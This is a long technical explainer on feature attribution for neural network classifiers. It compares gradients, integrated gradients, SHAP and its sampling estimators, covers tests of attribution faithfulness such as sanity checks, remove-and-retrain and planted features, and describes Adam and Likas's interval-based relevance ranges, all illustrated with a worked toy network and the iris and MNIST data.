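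Bach and colleagues also describe a simpler way to divide the output among the features, starting from a point on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. They multiply the slope for each feature at that point by the difference between the feature's present value and its value there. For the small network, the nearest boundary point is about (0.60, 0.41), and the attributions are +2.8 for x1 and +0.2 for x2. Compared with the boundary, the present value of x1 strongly supports the class, although its slope is negative. LRP does not require choosing a boundary point.

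### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, combine slopes with completeness. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and accumulates each feature's slope on the way:

attribution of feature i = (xi − xi′) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

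A feature's attribution is its change in value from x′ to x, multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the path. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Flat regions near the input are no longer a problem, because the path also crosses the region where the output rose. Since the method uses only slopes of the whole function, networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

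With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 increases by 0.25 at a slope of −8, so its attribution is −2, while that of x2 is +1. They sum to −1, the present logit of 3 minus the baseline's 4. The negative sign for x1 means that moving it from 0 to 0.25 lowered the logit. The sign does not always show how the logit would change if the feature increased from its present value. With a baseline of (1, −1), x1 decreases from 1 to 0.25 and its attribution is +6, although raising it from 0.25 would still lower the logit.

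Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero. The point (1, −1) meets this criterion because the small network gives it a class probability of 0.002. The point (0, 0) has a probability of 0.98, although it looks neutral. An analyst who uses zeros by habit would therefore give x1 the opposite sign from one who checks the baseline's score.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness lets the analyst check this error and add steps if needed. For example, if x2 stays at 0.5 and x1 moves from −1 to 0.25, the exact attribution of x1 is 6, while a sum with 20 steps gives 5.5 and one with 300 gives 5.97.

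A curved path would also satisfy completeness but would generally divide the output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line by showing that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that other sets of conditions do single out the method. One set combines completeness with linearity, a zero attribution for features the function ignores, and a condition on how attributions respond to changes in the function.

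### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In an explanation the features are the players. For any subset S of the features, v(S) is the classifier's expected output when only the features in S are known. Feature i contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) when it joins S. Its Shapley value is the average contribution over every order in which the n features could become known:

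φi = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S without i

Lundberg and Lee called their application of this formula SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Its reference value is the average output when no feature is known. The usual way to compute v(S) is to keep the known features at their current values, fill in the others from a background distribution, and average the outputs. This requires only queries to the model and background data.

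With a uniform background, |x1| averages 0.5 and x2 averages 0, so the small network's average logit is 0. Knowing that x1 is 0.25 raises the expected logit by 2, whether or not x2 is already known. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore +2 and that of x2 is +1, which add up to the logit of 3. The positive sign for x1 means that 0.25 supports the class more than a typical value of x1 does. For any background, the SHAP value of x1 is −2 plus eight times the average of |x1|, so it would be negative if that average were below 0.25.

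The background values that replace missing features need not be drawn independently of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, which fill in values that occur together with the known ones, and then assume independence as an approximation. The two versions differ substantially when features are correlated. If a model used only x2, but x1 and x2 were always equal in the data, the conditional version would divide the credit equally between them, while the independent version would give x1 none. The independent version therefore credits only features the model uses, whereas the conditional version can also credit features correlated with them. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP, the best-known estimator, uses the independent version by default.

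Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy together with two other properties: absent features get no attribution, and a feature's attribution does not fall when its contribution rises or stays the same in every subset. The theorem takes the rule for filling in missing features as given, so it does not determine which rule is right. It also does not rule out integrated gradients, which divide up a continuous function instead of one defined on subsets. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x1 the whole output of 1, because x1 is the smaller feature along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature a half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. They call a preference for either result somewhat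 subjective.

### Four values for one feature

| Method | Value for x1 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −8 | Change in the logit per unit of x1, for a very small increase from 0.25 |
| Linear fit over the whole range | 0 | Overall linear trend of the logit as x1 goes from −1 to 1 |
| SHAP, uniform background | +2 | Change in the expected logit when x1 goes from unknown to 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −2 | Change in the logit as x1 moves from 0 to 0.25 |

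The first two values are rates and the last two are amounts, so even their sizes are not comparable. Someone who can adjust x1 slightly needs the gradient, and someone who wants to know why this case scored above the average needs SHAP. Raising x1 because its SHAP value is +2 would lower the score. The zero slope correctly describes the trend across the range, but x1 can still change the logit by as much as 8.

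The effects of x1 and x2 are additive in this example, so neither SHAP nor integrated gradients depends on order or path. The two methods differ only in the comparison value. If SHAP used the single background point (0, 0), it would also give −2.

With the uniform background, a larger sample would bring a SHAP estimate closer to +2, not −2. Researchers have since used experiments and proofs to examine a separate question, whether people can use real explanations to answer the questions they have.

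### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Computing exact Shapley values for a general classifier requires its output for every subset of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and averaging over background data multiplies the number of evaluations. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues note in *Verified SHAP* (2026) that the exact calculation belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider harder than NP-hard ones. In practice, analysts estimate the values from a sample.

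Error can come from the choice of background points and from the choice of subsets. If an analyst draws 100 random background points for the small network, the SHAP value of x1 has a standard error of 0.23, so the estimate will usually fall between about 1.5 and 2.5. The choice of subsets causes no error for this network, because x1 contributes the same amount in every order, but it matters whenever features interact.

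The direct way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random feature orders and average each feature's contributions. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Each model evaluation helps estimate at most two features' values. Some estimators reuse each evaluation for all features, but their variance depends on the size of the outputs, which are usually much larger than the differences between them.

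Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses regression instead. Like LIME, it fits a linear function to the model's outputs for sampled subsets of features, but it weights each subset only by its size. A subset of s features out of n has weight (n − 1)/(C·s·(n − s)), where C is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Lundberg and Lee prove that fitting to all subsets with these weights gives the exact Shapley values as coefficients. Fitting to a sample gives estimates. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that these estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, and that they are exact when the features' contributions add up and the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine every coefficient.

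*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines regression and sampling. Its method, Tree MSR, fits decision trees to the outputs, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and then uses sampled subsets to estimate and add back what the trees missed. The error depends on how well the trees fit. The paper compares Tree MSR with earlier methods on eight data sets, allowing 40 evaluations per feature.

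| Estimator | Approach | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | Random orders | 0.00148 |
| Kernel SHAP | Linear fit | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP | Linear fit, with subset sizes sampled evenly | 0.00046 |
| Tree MSR | Tree fit with correction | 0.00014 |

The square roots of these figures correspond to errors of about 4% to 1% of the overall size of the attributions, far smaller than the gap between +2 and −2 that changing the definition produced for x1. However, Witter and colleagues used neural networks only for data sets with fewer than 30 features, where they could check every subset. For larger data sets they explained random forests, whose exact values are easy to compute and which a tree-based estimator is well suited to imitate. The results therefore do not show how accurate Tree MSR is for large neural networks. Tree MSR also did worse than Kernel SHAP with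 few evaluations.

Paired sampling is a simple change that improves almost all of these estimators. It evaluates each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. This works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs of such pairs. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that, with paired sampling, Kernel SHAP returns exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Kernel SHAP therefore accounts for pairwise interactions without fitting them.

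An estimate should also come with a measure of its uncertainty. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) proposes bootstrap methods, which repeatedly resample the evaluated subsets and record how much the Shapley values vary. The rule for computing v(S) stays fixed, so the error bars cover the choice of subsets but not the choice of background.

Boetius and colleagues replace statistical error bars with guaranteed bounds. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all feature subsets in one group and bounds a feature's contribution across the group using bound propagation, a family of techniques that includes interval arithmetic. If the bounds are too wide, it splits the group by whether the subsets contain some other feature, then bounds the contribution in each part. This closely resembles SIVIA, but VeriSHAP divides a collection of subsets instead of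 a box of inputs. It eventually reaches the exact value, and for a linear model it can do so in the first step. Its worst-case time is still exponential, but it handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods, so it is useful for checking the faster estimators on neural networks.

### The cost for large models

When a model is large, running it takes most of the time, so it can be worth choosing each subset carefully. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict the outputs of untested subsets and estimate how uncertain those predictions are. After each evaluation, the algorithm selects the subset expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. This requires fewer evaluations, but the selection itself can take hours or days.

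*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. It models only the differences between complementary subsets, which halves the data the Gaussian process must handle, and it updates the Gaussian process's settings less often. In experiments where each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive estimators given the same total time. At a tenth of a second each, 3,000 evaluations take five minutes for one explanation.

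An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so estimating Shapley values with 40 evaluations per feature would take 400,000 runs of the model, or about 11 hours at a tenth of a second each. Integrated gradients would typically need 20 to 300 slope calculations for the same image. Shapley values become practical if the analyst groups the pixels into patches, as LIME does. With 50 patches, 40 evaluations per patch would take a little over three minutes in total. Each patch then gets a single attribution, which does not show which of its pixels mattered.

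## 2018 to 2026: Testing whether explanations find the right features

Attributions are hard to check because researchers rarely know which features a trained network depends on. Many have therefore judged explanations by eye. For an image classifier, the attributions form a saliency map, which shows the estimated importance of each pixel, and the map looks right if it highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird.

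Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, explain why judging an explanation by eye is unreliable. If the map for an image of a bird highlights the background, either the explanation method is faulty or the classifier uses the background, and a viewer can't tell which. A map that highlights the bird may also be wrong, since a faulty method can highlight the bird even when the classifier uses the background. Their review found 362 publications on automatic tests, which they sorted into 41 types. The best-known tests damage the network, remove features from the input, or plant a feature whose role is known.

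### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it should at least change when that learning is destroyed. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

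Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM works out which image regions matter from the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a network.

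Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, because a map that stays the same when the network changes cannot help anyone find the network's faults. Passing is only weak evidence for a method, since its map may depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. For this reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

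The result can also depend on how one compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the integrated gradients attributions, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they compared absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the shape of the bird remained visible. The small network shows how this can happen. If a random weight of 5 replaces the −8 on |x1|, the attribution of x1 with a zero baseline changes from −2 to 1.25, so its sign flips but x1 still ranks above x2 in absolute value. In images of digits, a black baseline also gives every black background pixel an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit survives. Integrated gradients would therefore pass the test for someone who reads the signs, but might not for someone who looks only at the brightness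 of the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

A more serious objection is that the test depends on the task. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label is often the most prominent one, so an accurate map and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

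This narrows the original conclusion. Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least when the image contains something for the network to ignore. But on ordinary images, users still cannot tell a trained network from an untrained one by looking at the method's maps, so the maps are of little use for debugging on those images.

### Removing features

A more direct test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. As in SHAP, however, "removing" a feature means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

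In the small network at (0.25, 0.5), SHAP with a uniform background ranks x1 first (+2 against +1), while integrated gradients with a zero baseline rank x2 first (+1 against −2). Integrated gradients do better if removal means setting a feature to 0, because removing x1 then raises the logit from 3 to 5, while removing x2 lowers it to 2. SHAP does better if removal means setting x1 to 1 or x2 to −1, because removing x1 then lowers the logit to −3, while removing x2 lowers it only to 0. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the result also depends on how features are removed in image classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, shows that the scores also depend on how many pixels are removed together and on whether the predicted or the true class is measured.

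Interactions between inputs cause another problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that outputs "yes" if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing the first changes nothing, so the test wrongly marks it as irrelevant.

Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

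Their solution, remove-and-retrain, removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If the removed pixels mattered, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of images, training five networks for each setting. They also tried keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, where a good ranking should leave accuracy high. The table gives some of their ImageNet results.

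| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (%) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

In the removal test, the three basic methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image and take their average square and variance, respectively, clearly did best. The order almost reversed when only the top pixels were kept. Hooker and colleagues based their conclusions on the removal test because they thought the second test distinguished poorly between methods, with most scores close together.

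If accuracy falls sharply after retraining, the removed pixels very probably contained useful information. If it doesn't, the pixels may have been unimportant, or others may have contained the same information. The retrained network may also use different features from the network being explained. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original may have used only feature x1 while the new one does equally well with x2, in which case the test would reject a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several levels of removal should reveal such redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. This makes redundancy easier to detect, but the test still measures what is in the data more directly than what the original network used.

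### Blurred maps and negative attributions

Two later studies offer reasons for the surprising ImageNet results. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels without using an explanation. On bird photographs, removing 90% of the pixels at random left retrained networks 62.0% accurate, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area reduced accuracy to 5.3%. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps are easier to fill in than one large hole.

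A method can therefore score well just because its maps are smooth. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from various methods, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant designed to avoid some of the test's biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their score close to that of the best methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, so some of these two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores rather than abandon the test.

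Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a different fault, which concerns the sign of the attributions. Removing pixels from the highest attribution downwards leaves those with large negative values until last. These pixels count as evidence for another class, but a retrained network can still use them. In one image of a 7, the pixels with negative attributions traced a 1, and a retrained network can learn that this leftover 1 means "7". With 90% of the pixels removed in order of their integrated gradients attributions, networks retrained on handwritten digits were still 97.0% accurate, against 78.6% when pixels were removed at random.

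They therefore recommend keeping only the top pixels, the test that Hooker and colleagues had set aside. They argue that this test looked uninformative in 2018 because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions. The next table gives the accuracy of networks retrained on the top 10% of pixels.

| Images and network | Random (%) | Gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
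|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small network | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, WideResNet | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 photographs, EfficientNet | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated gradients came first each time. On STL-10 it led SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, by nine percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it led by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

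For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used a version of the test that needs less computation because it retrains only the network's final layer. The best method for a ResNet-50 was a smoothed form of integrated gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path. For a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network, ordinary integrated gradients did hardly better than chance, and the smoothed form was again much better. One possible reason is that effects can cancel along a straight path. For the function (x1 − x2)², moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two features equal, so both slopes stay at zero and both features get zero attribution, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the points off this line, which reveals the effect.

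These are the most useful recent rankings for image classifiers, but the test replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients use, which may give that method an advantage, as in the small network. Cai and colleagues also expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds and took the agreement as support for their test, so the result is not fully independent evidence for the method. But the failure on the Swin transformer shows that the test can contradict their expectation. The comparison covers only gradient-based methods, so it doesn't rank SHAP or LIME.

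### Planted features and purpose-built networks

Researchers who control the training data can set it up so that they know which features a classifier uses. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They altered the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that classifies new images accurately must be using the alteration.

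They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new images. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, with 69% of its attribution in the altered regions. Those regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%, and SHAP was only about halfway between chance and a perfect result. It worked best for watermarks, and better for large ones than for small ones, but developers most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark more often than its absence, although both were equally informative to the network.

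The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using these articles, because nothing else in the reviews predicted the random labels. Some researchers read attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes inside the network, as explanations. Articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

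Failing this test is strong evidence against an explanation, because it has attributed the decision to pixels or words that could not have helped the network. A pass doesn't show exactly which features the network used, since the test counts attribution anywhere in the watermark region as correct and the network may have used only one corner.

The main objection to such tests is that planting a feature does not force a network to use it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the planted objects near the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre. Zhou and colleagues found a similar flaw in an earlier test, which assumed that a classifier of dogs and birds relied on the background, although it could have relied on the animals alone. Random labels deal with this problem by making everything except the planted feature uninformative. Adam and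 Likas ran a simpler, opposite test, using random features with the iris data.

*AttributionLab* designs the network as well as the data. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do the same with small networks whose weights they chose by hand. Each network isolates one type of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another or a feature's effect depending on a category. They compare the approach to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time. Their tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements an attribution method.

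Knowing a network's formula does not settle which attribution is right, however. One of Lee and colleagues' tests requires a non-zero attribution for features whose zero value is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0. Integrated gradients must fail this test with a zero baseline, because the feature already equals the baseline, but could pass with a different one. The small network is also fully known, yet its x1 had four correct attributions. Tests on purpose-built networks are most convincing when all reasonable definitions of attribution give the same answer, as they do for a feature that the network ignores completely. *AttributionLab* cautions that testing only on designed networks could bias the results, since methods that do well on them may do worse on trained networks.

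### Measuring disagreement

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can still check whether different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

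Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. One of these, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Another, sign agreement, counts only the shared features that also have the same sign. In the small network, the gradient and SHAP both rank x1 above x2 by size but give x1 opposite signs, so for k = 1 their feature agreement is 1 and their sign agreement is 0.

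They compared six methods on four data sets, with results that varied widely:

- On COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several of the predictions made by a neural network.
- On news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words usually had the same rank in two explanations.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.
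- On the individual pixels of photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The authors suggest that disagreement may increase with the complexity of the model, because the true explanation becomes harder for each method to recover. In their COMPAS results, however, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which also measures amounts. Methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern held even for logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, where slopes are simple to compute exactly. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in what the methods are defined to measure.

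Two methods that agree may also both be wrong, since they may share a fault. But disagreement matters to anyone who has to act on an explanation. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could make explanations less confusing, but it changes the model, and agreement between methods would not show that the explanations are right.

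### Rankings for other kinds of data

No method performs best on every kind of data. For tabular data, Witter and colleagues measured how close each estimator came to exact Shapley values, but they did not test whether Shapley values identify the right features.

For language models, researchers can change an internal feature directly and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts. For a linear model, the sizes of the SHAP and integrated gradients attributions correlated at only 0.26 with the sizes of the measured effects, and their signs did not predict the direction of the effects. The model's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. For a small neural network, SHAP and integrated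 gradients both had a correlation of about 0.28 for size, and no method reliably predicted direction. The test itself may explain some of these low correlations, since those for size were higher when the researchers changed a feature only at the last word fragment instead of throughout the text.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures also give certain methods a built-in advantage. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers check whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that any method satisfying completeness passes automatically.

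Developers can choose a method by testing it themselves instead of relying on a general ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that is certain to use a known feature, similar to the fault the developer is worried about, and then checking whether the method finds that feature. For example, a developer worried about hospital watermarks on X-rays could plant a watermark, randomise the diagnoses and check whether the map highlights the watermark.

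## 2022: Estimating the range of each feature that keeps the decision

An attribution gives each feature one number, which does not show how far the feature could move before the decision changes. Adam and Likas estimate this range with a method they posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. For each feature, they hold the others at their present values and use SIVIA to find every value of that feature that keeps the output in a chosen band.

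For feature k of an input (x1, …, xn), the set they estimate is

{v in the range of feature k : F(x1, …, v, …, xn) lies in the output band}

Here F is the network's output for the class, and v takes the place of xk. The set may consist of several separate pieces.

For the small network at (0.25, 0.5) and a band of 0.8 to 1, x1 can range from −0.4517 to 0.4517, as before. With x1 held at 0.25, the logit is 2 + 2·x2, which must be at least 1.386, so x2 can range from −0.3069 to 1.

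The number of searches grows linearly with the number of features, which avoids the steep growth in computation that limited the earlier work of Adam and colleagues.

### Turning a range into a relevance score

Adam and Likas reason that a feature matters more to a decision if fewer of its values are compatible with it. They define the relevance of a feature as

R = 1 − (total length of the qualifying values) / (length of the feature's whole range)

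Both features of the small network have a range of length 2. The qualifying values of x1 cover a length of 0.903, so its R is 0.548. The qualifying values of x2 cover a length of 1.307, so its R is 0.347.

Unlike a slope, R does not depend on units, because measuring petals in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies both lengths by ten. Taking the logarithm of a feature would change R, since it stretches some parts of the range more than others.

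The formula needs extra rules for when SIVIA confirms no qualifying values. If some boxes remain undecided, Adam and Likas assume that isolated values qualify and that the resolution is too coarse to confirm them, so they set R to 1. But an undecided box does not prove this, because the computed interval may be too wide. If no boxes remain undecided, no value of the feature can bring the output into the band, so they set R to 0.

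Setting R to 0 in the last case makes the measure jump. If x1 in the small network is 0.57, x2 must be at least 0.973 to bring the output into the band, and the R of x2 is 0.987. If x1 rises to 0.58, no permitted value of x2 is high enough, and the R of x2 drops to 0. A feature can therefore score 0 either because every value gives an output in the band or because none does.

The zero rule can apply only when the present output lies outside the band under study, as it does for the correct class of a misclassified input. If the output is already in the band, the feature's present value qualifies, so SIVIA must return a confirmed or undecided box containing that value. Adam and Likas, however, expect the rule to apply mainly when they check what keeps the outputs for other classes low.

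### Direction and distance

The R of x1 does not depend on the current value of x1, because the search replaces that value. At (0.45, 0.5), the small network's probability is 0.802, and raising x1 by just 0.002 would move the probability out of the band. Yet the R of x1 is 0.548, the same as at (0.25, 0.5), where x1 can rise much further before the probability leaves the band.

For the same reason, R does not show the direction of a feature's effect. At the mirrored input (−0.25, 0.5), the slope for x1 changes from −8 to 8, but the range of qualifying values and R stay the same.

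Comparing a feature's present value with the edges of its range shows which change would end the decision first; R alone is not enough. At x1 = 0.25 the upper edge is 0.202 away and the lower edge 0.702 away, so an increase would take the output out of the band sooner than a decrease. At x1 = −0.25 a decrease would do so sooner. For x2, only a decrease, of 0.807, would do so. In other networks, the nearer edge may not be in the direction the slope suggests, since a score may rise at first and then fall sharply.

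### Iris flowers

For their main experiments, Adam and Likas trained a network with two hidden neurons to classify the iris flowers from four measurements. They scaled each measurement to range from −1 to 1 in the data. They trained on all 150 flowers because they wanted to demonstrate the method rather than measure accuracy on new flowers.

The table gives their results for the 17th flower of the species versicolor, with an output band of 0.8 to 1.

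| Feature | R | Share of the range that keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.249 | 75% |
| Sepal width | 0.0 | 100% |
| Petal length | 0.695 | 30% |
| Petal width | 0.210 | 79% |

Petal lengths in the data run from 1.0 to 6.9 centimetres, so about 1.8 centimetres of that range would keep this flower's output in the band.

An R of 0 for sepal width means only that no change in sepal width alone would take the output below 0.8, so Adam and Likas's description of it as "totally irrelevant" to this prediction is too strong. In the small network at (0.25, 0.5), x2 has an R of 0 for an output band of 0.5 to 1, although it can change the logit by 4 and strongly affects how far x1 can move. The output stays in that band for x1 up to 0.75 when x2 is 1, but only up to 0.25 when x2 is −1.

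Adam and Likas draw the ranges as relevance maps, with one row per flower. Red marks the values that keep the output in the band, blue marks those that do not, and thin yellow lines mark the undecided boxes between them. Stacking the rows for a whole species combines many local explanations into a broader view of the classifier. For this network, petal length was the most relevant feature for all three species.

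This network misclassified one versicolor as a virginica, number 84 in the full data set, which has sepals of 6.0 by 2.7 centimetres and petals of 5.1 by 1.6. Adam and Likas distinguish two questions about such an error. The first is why the network chose virginica, which can be answered by finding the ranges that produce a high virginica output. The second is which values prevented the right answer, and this requires the ranges that would produce a high versicolor output.

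On the versicolor map, all four of the flower's values fall outside the qualifying ranges. Adam and Likas conclude that each value is incompatible with the other three. This is correct, but it would be true of any input whose output lies outside the band, because checking any feature's present value with the others fixed means checking the same failing combination. The pattern therefore cannot show which feature is responsible.

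The distance to the qualifying values is more informative and resembles a counterfactual explanation. For example, the small network gives a probability of only 0.55 at (0.6, 0.5). Lowering x1 by 0.148 would bring the output into the band, but no permitted change to x2 alone would.

### A larger network and two random features

Adam and Likas also trained a network with eight hidden neurons on the same flowers, and its relevance maps looked very different. Sepal length and sepal width had zero relevance for every setosa. For virginica, both features seemed to matter more than they had in the smaller network.

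The difference does not mean that the method failed, since each map describes its own network and not the species.

In the larger network, the qualifying ranges of the two sepal measurements for virginica were also broken into pieces, some so small that they appeared as dark specks surrounded by SIVIA's repeated cuts. A slope cannot show such gaps, and neither can R, which adds up the lengths of the pieces.

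To test whether the method identifies useless features, Adam and Likas added two columns of random numbers to the iris data and trained another network with two hidden neurons. For nearly all flowers, the random features had no relevance. Adam and Likas suggest that the few exceptions lay close to a boundary between classes.

The result is encouraging, but such a wide band makes it easy to achieve. If a flower's output is close to 1, a random feature can affect it slightly without ever taking it below 0.8, and the feature's R is then exactly 0. A narrow band would have been a stricter test. Adam and Likas did use a band only about a ten-thousandth wide, but in a separate experiment with the original four features. The qualifying ranges shrank, in some cases to isolated values, so relevance rose.

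### Handwritten digits

Adam and Likas's digit network had 100 hidden neurons and classified 96.90% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. For each selected image, they ran a separate search for each of the 784 pixels and mapped the relevances, with white for the highest values and black for zero.

The search usually had a resolution of about a hundred-thousandth. If a pixel's qualifying range has one edge, the search takes at least 37 evaluations of the network, so an image needs up to roughly 29,000 evaluations, or more where the computed intervals are too wide. That is manageable for a network with one hidden layer.

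The maps mostly highlighted the edges or the body of the digit, but some pixels well away from it also appeared relevant. Adam and Likas leave this as an open question.

The output band may be responsible. For the digits, the band started at the network's own score for the correct digit rather than at a fixed value such as 0.8. If that score was 0.995, the band ran from 0.995 to 1, so a pixel value qualified only if it did not lower the score.

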